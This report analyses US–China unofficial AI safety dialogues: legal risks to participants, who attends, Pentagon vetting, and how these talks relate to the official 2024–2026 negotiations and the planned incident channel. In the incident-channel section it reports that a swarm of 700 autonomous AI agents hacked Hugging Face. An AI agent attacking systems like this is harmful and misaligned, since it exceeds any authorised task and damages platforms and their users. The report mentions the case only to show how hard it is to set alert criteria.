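An organiser who had planned a mid-June session where an American would demonstrate Fable 5 to scientists from several countries would have had to cancel it. The same session would have been allowed in July. The directive barred Canadians and Singaporeans too, so leaving out the Chinese guests would not have helped.

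It was also unclear what law the government was relying on. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that in August five Democratic senators asked the administration to identify the legal authority behind its export control orders and explain what recourse companies had. A company with a large legal department can cope with a few weeks of confusion, but a small non-profit that has already paid for flights may decide not to organise another meeting.

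### Chinese law

Chinese participants face broader laws and heavier penalties. China revised its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", as well as formal state secrets. The law doesn't define those interests. An expanded state secrets law, in effect since May 2024, requires people with access to secrets to get approval before travelling abroad. Chinese courts can punish espionage with life in prison or, in the gravest cases, death.

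Under China's counter-espionage law, the authorities can also bar citizens from going abroad if they think the trip could endanger national security. They don't have to accuse the traveller of a crime.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards whom they had met. Because this guidance was not a published law, a Chinese engineer could not look it up to check whether it also covered travel to other countries, such as Singapore.

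Foreigners who go to China also risk detention. In December 2018, days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the US government's request, China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a think tank, and held him for nearly three years. In 2019 it detained a Japanese historian for about two months, although a state institution, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had invited him to Beijing. Neither case involved AI, but both men did work much like that of people who attend unofficial dialogues.

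### One trip to Singapore

Suppose an American citizen who tests models for an AI company attends a private meeting in Singapore. A Chinese university pays for her flight. She shows slides about an unreleased model to staff of a Chinese institute on the Entity List, signs a joint statement and later briefs an official.

| What she does | Law it raises | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the flight | FARA; sanctions | Whether she does anything for the host in return, and whether the Treasury has blocked the host |
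| Shows the slides | Export controls; Entity List | Whether they contain unpublished technology |
| Signs the statement | Logan Act | Whether she publishes it or uses it to negotiate with a government |
| Briefs a Chinese official | Logan Act | Whether she is trying to change Beijing's position in a dispute with Washington, and has permission |
| Briefs an American official | FARA | Whether she does so at the host's request |

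The slides carry the most legal risk. If a slide shows only that the model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks, she could argue that the figure doesn't help anybody build or use anything. A slide containing the prompts and software that produced the score looks much more like technology, and because the institute is listed, she would probably need a licence to share it. Holding the meeting in Singapore doesn't help, because the rules apply to exchanges abroad. Her employer could solve the export problem by putting the slides on its website the week before, if it were willing to let everyone see them.

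The university's payment for her flight is harmless by itself. But if the university asks her to tell the Commerce Department that the institute's listing is unfair, and she does, a prosecutor could use both the request and the payment as evidence that she was acting for the university. If she instead tells the department what she learned because she thinks it should know, she is acting for herself, even though the university paid for her flight. It would still be safer for her employer to pay.

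The institute's staff also take legal risks by joining the dialogue. If one of them describes a failed test of a Chinese model, an official could later decide that the failure concerned national security. The American can at least have a lawyer check her slides against published regulations before she leaves.

### The chance of prosecution and the fear of it

An American who keeps to published material, takes no instructions and pays her own way has very little chance of facing prosecution. The Logan Act has led to only two indictments in more than two centuries, so the chance of being charged under it is close to zero. FARA cases are more common, but current policy reserves criminal charges for conduct that resembles spying. Export controls pose a greater risk because the Commerce Department can fine a company without proving that anyone meant to break the rules, so a single careless mistake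 could lead to a fine.

These odds may not reassure the company's lawyer, who will get the blame if an engineer breaks the law in Singapore but no credit if a contact she made there helps calm a crisis five years later. It is easier for the lawyer to say no, and nobody outside the company will hear about it. There is no public count of people who have declined invitations for legal reasons, so we don't know how many people legal caution keeps away. It probably most affects those who work with unreleased models, whose knowledge the dialogues most need.

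Participants can also get into trouble without breaking any law. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see a meeting as improper dealing with an adversary, and that officials may treat it as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy. A senator who mentions the Logan Act on television could damage a participant's career even if nobody is convicted.

The US government could remove much of the doubt with little effort. The Commerce Department could explain which kinds of test results Americans may discuss with listed institutes, and the FARA unit could publish an opinion on a typical dialogue. Bondi's memorandum already makes public guidance one of the unit's priorities. Until such guidance appears, organisers have to rely on lawyers, and the FARA opinions those lawyers consult are often short and heavily redacted.

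American participants face many vague laws, but prosecutors seldom use these laws against people like them, and they can defend themselves in independent courts. Chinese participants may have fewer doubts about whether they can attend, because the state usually decides for them. But its approval protects them only while it lasts. If relations between the two countries worsen, prosecutors could use a conversation that officials had encouraged as evidence against a Chinese scientist, who would have little chance of winning in court.

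## Whether the participants are already convinced and far from power

Laws and cautious employers keep some people away from these dialogues, and organisers leave out others. Critics say the remaining participants already agree with one another and have little influence on their governments. These are separate complaints, because a meeting could be full of convinced participants who run ministries or sceptics who have no influence.

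### How the guest list forms

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to look for people who want to solve the problem under discussion, appreciate how hard it is, and can look beyond official positions. Ideally, these people also have good connections to the groups the dialogue hopes to influence. This is sensible advice for a three-day meeting with 20 places, but it tends to exclude officials who think runaway AI is science fiction. It also tends to exclude people who think the main AI danger is China itself, a view Kimmel attributes to some American policymakers. The guide does recommend inviting both hawks and doves, but those labels refer to attitudes to the other country, and a China hawk may be as worried about rogue AI as everyone else in the room.

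Funders influence the guest list too. A foundation worried about human extinction will tend to pay for meetings about extinction, which attract people who share that worry. The source of the money can also affect who listens afterwards. The Pugwash Conferences took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered biased towards communism, and Guest and colleagues think this reduced the conferences' credibility in the United States.

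Sceptics also exclude themselves. Someone who thinks that talking to Beijing is useless is unlikely to spend a week doing it, and a politician who has attacked such meetings would look foolish attending one. Critics of a government may stay away too. Herman Joseph Kraft's *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track 2 Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000) found that many campaign groups were hesitant to join the region's unofficial security talks even when invited. They doubted that the talks would change anything and worried that attending would help legitimise the status quo.

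Suppose, for example, that 100 officials in Washington have some say over whether Chinese inspectors may see American companies' training records. Twenty favour the idea, 30 are undecided and 50 oppose it. The organiser of a Track 1.5 meeting invites ten supporters, five undecided officials and five opponents. Eight supporters and two undecided officials accept, and all the opponents decline.

The meeting therefore starts with 80% support for an idea that has 20% support in Washington. Two days of good discussion persuade the two undecided Americans, and all ten tell their Chinese counterparts that they favour inspections. All ten are sincere, but support in Washington has risen only from 20 officials to 22.

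The Chinese participants learned very little about the odds that America would accept inspections, because they would have heard the same unanimous support whether Washington had only a dozen supporters or 60. They could still easily go home believing that America is ready. They would have learned more if one opponent had come and changed sides.

### Kimmel's survey

Kimmel's September 2026 survey of seven former US officials and six people from Track II and AI safety offers a little evidence of such a gap. The former officials had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Both groups rated the same 12 possible topics for official talks.

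Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility was the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress despite the many ways US–China dialogues fail. Value was how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some topics came from the list of promising subjects by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely shared code that much other software depends on. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

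When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects led:

- how current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

He thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align.

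Thirteen people is a tiny sample. Kimmel found the former officials through his own professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals, so neither group is representative. If a 50% chance corresponds to the middle of the scale, a single person could change whether a topic counts as feasible. Six scores of 3 and one of 4 average 3.14, just above the middle, but the average falls to 2.86 if the seventh person gives a 2 instead. So a second survey might easily find one feasible topic, or four.

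The difference between the groups is harder to dismiss because it appeared on almost every topic. But these aren't a dozen separate findings, since two or three habitual optimists among six people would raise all the scores.

The survey also doesn't show which group is right. The former officials know how talks with China fail, but they may be too quick to assume that AI talks will go the same way. The governments had already agreed on one of the two topics they rated feasible, so they may partly have been rating what they had seen done before. Track II participants probably wouldn't spend time on dialogue if they expected little from it. Because the former officials were American, their scores don't show what Beijing would accept, nor do they show what the people now in charge in Washington think.

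Kimmel draws the modest conclusion that AI safety experts need a better message for policymakers worn down by years of difficult talks. To illustrate the distance between the two groups, he mentions Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China is reluctant to offer the transparency such a deal would need.

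### Who attends

The phrase "already convinced" best fits the scientists' dialogues. IDAIS names 47 people who signed at least one statement from its first three meetings. The table groups them by the main job the organisers list for them. A participant who disagreed could have left without signing, so these lists may make the meetings look more united than they were.

| Meeting | Signatories | Had signed an earlier statement | Company staff |
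|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 20 | – | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 | 12 | Four, all from Chinese companies |
| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 19 | Two, from Zhipu and Anthropic |

Eleven people signed all three statements, including the two co-founders of the organisation that runs the meetings. Returning participants can build on earlier work, but their agreeing a third time is little evidence that the view is spreading. The 14 newcomers in Venice are more informative. They included a former Irish president and an official from Singapore's technology regulator. The organisers list nobody as holding a military post or as a serving member of the American or Chinese government.

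Concordia AI found in May 2024 that security dialogues have the opposite imbalance, with too few technical and industry voices. Xu and Sun (2024) made the same complaint a month later in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*. Sun works at the Tsinghua centre behind the Brookings dialogue, so the criticism comes from inside the field, but it probably isn't independent of Concordia's finding because the article lists Concordia's newsletter among its sources.

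Xu and Sun worry that without scientists and engineers a dialogue will dwell on geopolitics and neglect practical matters such as how to test a model. They also expect academics to concentrate on technical questions instead of being alarmist about existential risk. But the scientists who met in Beijing three months earlier discussed that risk with Chinese officials. Adding scientists to a security dialogue would bring expertise but might not make the discussion calmer.

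How far participants are from power depends partly on the country. In Shanghai, as in Beijing the year before, the scientists took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. IDAIS describes no comparable session with the American government. The American side of the security dialogues relies heavily on former officials, whose contacts become less useful when another party takes office. Colin Kahl, for example, served in Biden's Pentagon and probably has less access to officials under Trump.

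### The price of getting closer

Kraft called this trade of independence for influence the "autonomy dilemma". His main example is ASEAN-ISIS, a network of policy institutes in Southeast Asia. From 1993 its representatives met the region's foreign ministers every year, and their advice helped create an official security forum, the ASEAN Regional Forum. Few AI dialogues have that much access.

But some of the network's newer members were government agencies and behaved like them. After Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia in 1997, several institutes drafted a critical statement. Others objected that it violated the principle of non-interference. The network never issued the statement, but the draft still reached some foreign ministers.

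The founders of a related body, the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, had hoped that an unofficial forum would be a safe place to discuss Taiwan with Chinese participants. But China would join only if the council never discussed Taiwan, and the other members agreed. By 2009, Chinese representatives would let Taiwanese scholars attend the council's general conference only if they were on a pre-approved list.

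Even the claim to speak personally can become a formality. Brian Job, in *Track 2 Diplomacy* (2003), quotes a regular participant in the council's meetings who said officials would begin with "this is my personal view" and then repeat the party line. When one didn't, it caused confusion.

Kraft also found a drawback to independence. Activist meetings that were free to attack governments seldom had an audience able and willing to act on what participants said. The council's study groups, despite their limits, were supplying reports to official meetings by 2009. Kraft concluded that Track II might have to accept the dilemma.

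The usefulness of an AI dialogue depends largely on which subjects the organizers drop to get participants to attend. Scientists can design a test for dangerous models without mentioning Taiwan, but a dialogue about military AI can't avoid it as easily, because Taiwan is one of the most likely places for American and Chinese forces to clash.

### Going home with a changed mind

A dialogue that succeeds in making participants more sympathetic to the other side can also reduce their influence, because colleagues at home may no longer trust their judgement. The psychologist Herbert Kelman spent more than three decades on unofficial efforts to resolve conflicts, chiefly between Israelis and Palestinians. His workshops brought in politically influential people who could take new ideas home. *Coalitions across conflict lines* (Kelman, 1993) considers how the conflict between two communities interacts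 with the conflicts inside each.

Such meetings can bring people together. Kellen, Bekerman and Maoz (2013), in *An Easy Coalition*, analysed transcripts of a Track II workshop and found that its Jewish Israeli and Palestinian participants formed a shared identity that included both groups. This probably made the conversation easier, but people outside the workshop had not shared the experience.

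The change may not last either. Kelman explains in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation* that new attitudes can exist alongside the old ones without replacing them, and that events may bring the old ones back in full force. An American engineer who trusted her Chinese counterparts in Singapore may stop trusting them after the next cyberattack.

He also distinguishes personal trust from "working trust", a pragmatic belief that the other side wants peace for its own reasons. Working trust is probably enough for most AI dialogues, and it is easier to defend at home. The engineer can tell a sceptical senator that Chinese scientists fear losing control of AI because that would hurt China, without vouching for their goodwill.

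According to Guest and colleagues, several people associated with the Pugwash conferences lost standing, and the Johnson administration avoided engaging with Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Nobody seems to have studied whether people who attend AI dialogues also lose standing.

### Access to American officials

The Pentagon has made it harder for its staff to attend outside events. In July 2025 it withdrew officials from the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual conference, and began vetting every event to which its staff were invited. Its spokesman said the Pentagon did not want to lend its name to events that "run counter to the values of this administration" (Bertuca, 2025, *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*).

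Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out principles for the vetting in a memo that September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the memo does not limit staff to hosts who agree with the department, but it favours hosts who behave "professionally" and events with broad audiences. It would be hard to argue that a closed meeting of 20 people has a broad audience.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Implementation of Department of the Navy Guidance on Marine Corps Personnel Participation* (2025) applies the memo to Marines and civilian staff. They need written approval to take part in an outside event in their official capacity, and "mere attendance" counts as taking part. The request must name the host and any known participants, state whether the Chatham House rule applies, and explain the benefits of going. For a colonel or anyone more junior, the first general or senior civilian above them decides.

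The rules leave several ways around this. They exempt meetings between militaries and events that the department hosts, so people returning from a dialogue can still brief officers inside the Pentagon. They don't apply to diplomats or retired generals. The Marine Corps rules may not cover officers who attend Track 1.5 talks as private individuals, either, though a careful officer would probably ask first.

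Uncertainty may keep more people away than refusals do. Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, a secondhand account of Politico's reporting, describes defence officials who avoided think tanks while they waited for clearer guidance. The Pentagon was still limiting such contacts over a year later. ABC News' *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (2026) reports a Republican senator's statement in November 2026 that the Pentagon's new restrictions on Canada were largely about attendance at think-tank and social events. There is no public record of an American officer missing an AI dialogue because of these restrictions or the uncertainty about them, but such refusals would rarely become public.

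The vetting also creates an American version of the autonomy dilemma. Critics usually point to the Chinese participants, who need their state's approval to attend. Now an organiser who wants a serving American officer to attend also has a reason to drop a speaker the administration dislikes.

### When sceptics are needed

Defenders of these dialogues have a good reason to start with sympathetic people. A group designing a test of whether a model can copy itself will get little done if one member keeps questioning whether the group should meet. Guest and colleagues expect rivals to find it easier to work together on technical questions, because these more often have clear right answers.

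One of their precedents is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where participants, mostly scientists, discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They considered precautions such as altering organisms so that they could not live outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health later adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement. Paul Berg, the main organiser, also invited journalists and thought their presence kept the public from seeing the conference as a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. AI scientists have a harder task because no single agency funds AI research in both the United States and China.

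Inviting unconvinced people is also risky. Guest and colleagues report that they and people they know have repeatedly seen listeners respond to warnings about AI partly by wanting their own side to build it faster. A hawk who had thought AI was overrated might become convinced that it could win a war.

Sceptics become necessary when a proposal asks a government to give something up. Researchers and like-minded colleagues can start work on a method for checking training logs. But before they present it as something Washington could accept, they should show it to an official who expects China to cheat and ask what would satisfy him. If he says nothing would, they learn how hard the politics will be. If he says inspectors must choose which chips to examine, they can design for that early instead of spending two years on a version that lets the host choose.

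Sceptical officials don't have to attend the dialogue, because American participants can test the proposal on them at home. Kimmel suggests that governments also ask for public comments before official AI talks, as Washington did for a new US–China trade board after the May 2026 summit. This could bring in objections from people no organiser would invite.

If a sceptic does attend, a shared profession may help. An experienced organiser cited by Guest and colleagues suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where their wider delegations are stuck. Similarly, a hawkish American cyber officer might find more to discuss with a Chinese counterpart than with an American philosopher. The scientists' Shanghai statement already asks governments to accept red lines that others can verify, so their dialogue probably now needs people like that officer.

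## Whether unofficial talks replace official negotiation or prepare it

A cyber officer who helps write a good red line still can't commit his government to it. Only official negotiators can do that, so it matters how unofficial talks affect official ones. Supporters think they help governments start negotiating, while some critics think they make it easier to delay. Between May 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI, let them lapse and started again, which provides a short record for testing both views.

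### The two claims

The displacement claim is that governments negotiate less, or less seriously, because unofficial talks exist. Unofficial talks might take money and expert attention that official negotiations need. They might also relieve political pressure, because a president asked what he is doing about dangerous AI can point to the scientists meeting in Singapore. A government that gains from delay could send professors to discuss inspections for ten years while refusing to admit any inspectors.

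Unofficial participants are said to prepare official negotiation by doing slow work that officials would otherwise have to do. They learn what the other side means by its terms, drop unproductive subjects, and get to know people the negotiators will need. This is supposed to help official talks start sooner or get further.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the unofficial talks, but the two claims predict different things. If unofficial talks replace official negotiation, demand for official talks should fall as unofficial ones multiply, and officials should sometimes cite unofficial talks as a reason to wait. If unofficial talks prepare official negotiation, official delegations should arrive with similar agendas, and some of their language should come from earlier unofficial drafts.

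The Oslo talks of 1993 are the classic case of unofficial talks preparing an official negotiation. Official negotiations between Israel and the Palestinians in Washington had stalled when two Israeli academics began meeting members of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Norway. They drafted a statement of principles. Israel did not send a senior diplomat to take over until May, and the two sides signed an agreement in September. The academics' draft went directly into an official negotiation, which is the kind of evidence needed to show preparation. Oslo also bypassed the official delegates in Washington, most of whom knew nothing about it.

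Middle East arms control is weak evidence that unofficial talks replace official negotiation. Official regional talks broke down in 1995, mainly because Egypt wanted to discuss Israel's nuclear programme and Israel refused. Universities and institutes kept holding unofficial meetings on regional security for years, and the official talks never resumed. But the dispute over Israel's programme was enough on its own to stop the official talks.

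### Geneva and the gap

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that a National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side. China's foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania, not its arms control department. According to Singer, the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

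Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva, but Asia Society describes technical expertise there as "sorely lacking." Both could be right if a few specialists attended but diplomats ran the meeting.

The Geneva talks cast some doubt on the claim that unofficial dialogues prepare official negotiation, because the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already been meeting for about five years. If such meetings prepared governments well, each delegation should have known what the other planned to discuss. Defenders can reply that the delegations may have known and come anyway, and that a shared glossary would not have persuaded Washington to give up its chip controls.

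The two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks after Geneva, though Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel and the envoy's post both disappeared with the Biden administration. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because the channel was run by generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials rather than by institutions with technical capacity and authority over AI models. Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to arrange another meeting before Trump took office, so neither his arrival nor the trade war he escalated with China in 2025 explains why they didn't.

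Over the same period, the number of unofficial dialogues grew from eight to 12, by Concordia AI's rough counts. This is the best evidence for the displacement claim, though it shows only that the two developments happened at the same time. Four more series of private meetings, each with perhaps a few dozen participants, seem too small to have held back official talks between two governments.

People close to the unofficial dialogues also kept asking for official ones. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, lists several examples from 2026. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. Fu Ying, the former head of the Tsinghua centre that works with Brookings, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.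 Her successors at the centre published proposals for official talks in the week of the May summit. These examples suggest that unofficial dialogue was not relieving the pressure for negotiation, since its own participants were adding to that pressure.

### Starting again in 2026

After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, Trump told reporters they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026) records that when asked which guardrails, he said the ones "we talk about all the time". China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Washington issued no matching statement, which Asia Society took as a sign that the US was less ready than China.

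Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took 18. On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's economy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

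China Daily reported this AI discussion as part of the two countries' trade consultations, and trade negotiators were in charge. That matters for the claim that unofficial talks prepare official negotiation. The unofficial AI dialogues had spent years introducing retired generals, scientists and former Biden officials to their Chinese counterparts, and few of those contacts would have been much use to the Treasury.

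The presidents confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a Yonhap report. China's foreign ministry announced the same two things, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. On 28 September a ministry spokesman repeated that China was willing to keep talking through the intergovernmental dialogue (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026).

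Beijing calls the official dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue, but Washington calls it the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In the unofficial dialogues, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, which some participants want to ban. The White House now uses it for AI in general, so an American official who says that SI must stay under human control may be talking about an ordinary drone. The White House introduced this ambiguity within a week, although unofficial groups had worked for years on bilingual glossaries to prevent such confusion.

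### What happened in November

China's foreign ministry said the next round of the AI dialogue would take place in November, while the White House promised it "by November 2026". Yonhap's reporter thought the White House probably meant the presidents' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report republished by ChinaTechNews. A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date.

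Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting at which Trump also raised farm exports, Iran and oil shipments. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Two results on AI became public. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His exact words are uncertain. BigGo is an aggregator, and its version of another remark Trump made that day differs from Ng's quotation, which suggests that someone translated his words out of English and back.

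Trump also said that day that he opposed strong rules on AI and would not allow them. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

The other result, according to Bessent, was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He described it in a CNBC interview on 20 November, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how much further. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first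 rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

It is unclear whether the separate AI talks due in November took place. Reuters and Ng describe the presidents' meeting but mention no session of the new dialogue. The White House may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, which would fit Yonhap's reading. Either way, the only results with a clear public source are those Trump and Bessent described to American television. Nothing shows that the two sides exchanged testing methods, which Bessent had expected them to do.

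### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on. It is meant to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its AI. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises, and that it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first.

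Much about the channel was still undecided two months after the agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it, which incidents to report or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

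An incident from July 2026 shows how hard those criteria would be to write. According to Lim and Kok, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face is not Chinese, but Chinese developers publish models there, and the next swarm might attack a bank in Shanghai. Washington could reasonably say that such a case did not concern Beijing, while Beijing could reasonably say that it had been promised a warning about exactly this kind of case.

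The channel also leaves out the companies, which will often know about a runaway model before their governments do. It also works only if someone answers, and Beijing did not answer in several military crises. Lim and Kok add an older example from 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told them the channel was within easy reach for both countries, but the question was whether they would use it well.

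### A third explanation

The sequence would also make sense if unofficial dialogue hardly mattered. Official talks may have stopped because of politics and restarted because AI models suddenly became dangerously good at hacking at a time when both presidents wanted better relations.

The timing suggests that Mythos may have helped prompt the official talks. Anthropic revealed the model in April 2026, and in May Trump and Xi agreed to talk. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the White House spent weeks just before the summit arguing over how to regulate the release of such models, after denouncing such regulation for more than a year. Bessent, who had warned that AI could help criminals attack American banks at scale, then took charge of the dialogue. Sheehan, in the ChinaTalk transcript, calls Mythos the biggest change since the previous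 September. Mythos worried people in Beijing too. An essay that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations published during Trump's visit used it to illustrate how quickly AI's risks were growing.

| Episode | Displacement | Preparation | Politics and the cyber shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No clear prediction | Poor fit: the agendas clashed after years of unofficial talks | Good fit: Beijing wanted chips and Washington refused |
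| The two-year gap | Good fit: unofficial dialogues grew while official talks stopped | Fits only if preparation takes years | Good fit for 2025, weaker for late 2024 |
| The restart in 2026 | Poor fit: official talks resumed when unofficial dialogues were most numerous | Good fit | Good fit: Mythos appeared a month before the agreement to talk |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No clear prediction | Poor fit: the presidents left their guardrails undefined | Good fit: Trump opposed strong rules |

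Politics and the cyber shock from Mythos best fit the resumption of official talks in May, partly because "politics" is vague enough to explain almost anything, including a failure to resume them. The Mythos explanation is more specific and easier to believe. The two governments had ignored the subject for two years, so it would have been a remarkable coincidence if they had taken it up again that month for unrelated reasons. But Trump's trip had its own trade agenda and might have produced an AI announcement anyway.

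The cyber shock may have prompted the official talks, and unofficial dialogues may also have prepared them. A frightening model may get two presidents to agree to talk, but their officials still need something to discuss. The content of the talks is therefore a better test of whether unofficial dialogues prepared them than their timing is.

### Looking for direct evidence

The most useful evidence about what the November talks would cover comes from an October article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The article draws on conversations with core participants in US–China Track II talks and with people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. One of the people involved in the negotiations said time had been very tight in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

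The article predicted that officials would discuss three issues. The first was how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. The second was which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. The third was how to involve more countries.

Unofficial groups had already worked on much of this. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared their understandings of "loss of control" in Dubai in November 2025, and the group that went to Thailand in 2024 drafted standards for investigating accidents. We would expect this overlap if unofficial talks prepare official negotiation. However, negotiators could have reached the same questions on their own, since anyone designing an alert system would soon ask what to report and how fast. The article also shows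 only that the same journalist spoke to both groups, not that negotiators had read a Track II paper.

Some of the evidence is also discouraging. In 2023, members of the Brookings–Tsinghua terminology group started asking what AI's risks were. Three years later, officials still had to begin by asking each other what a major risk is. Either the unofficial answers had not reached the officials, or the officials did not find them good enough.

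The incident channel can be checked against the three conditions for influence: priority, contact and match. On 12 May, Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre publicly proposed communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents, four months before Bessent announced the American proposal. That is some evidence of priority, but governments have wanted crisis hotlines since the 1960s, so officials could have thought of one without him. Contact is unknown. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs the digital economy dialogue, but the governments had agreed on the channel by then. Match is hard to judge because neither government has published the channel's rules.

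Sarah Beran's account of the military talks is still the clearest testimony that American officials brought ideas from Track II back into formal channels. Nobody of similar rank has said the same about the 2026 AI dialogue.

There is even less direct evidence that unofficial talks displace official ones. No American or Chinese official appears to have publicly given unofficial dialogue as a reason to postpone official talks. Officials who saw it as a reason would have little reason to admit it, but critics have not produced a leaked memo or a former official's account either. Kimmel's remark about governments that like to talk and do nothing is only an informed guess about motives.

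The claim that unofficial talks take money from official ones is also weak, because the foundations that fund the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings would not otherwise be paying the Treasury's negotiators. Expert attention is scarcer than money, since few people understand both frontier AI and Chinese politics, and they are not advising officials during a week spent in Dubai. Still, most of them work outside government, and officials could ask for their help at any time.

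### When official talks are empty

Unofficial talks that displace official ones do harm only if the official talks would have achieved something. Several observers doubt that the official talks of 2026 would have. The Next Web described Trump's remarks in May as more a procedural signal than a policy announcement. Four months later, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nothing had been signed.

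Asia Society's explanation is that neither government has put expertise and authority in the same institution. Within the US government, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their systems, but only voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. Treasury Secretary Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and his department has traditionally had little to do with AI.

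China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army all have an interest in AI, but no body in Beijing has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. Asia Society argues that if two leaders endorse talks without such institutions behind them, they get "a channel, not a process". Unofficial experts can supply some of the missing knowledge about testing, but not the authority to judge those risks.

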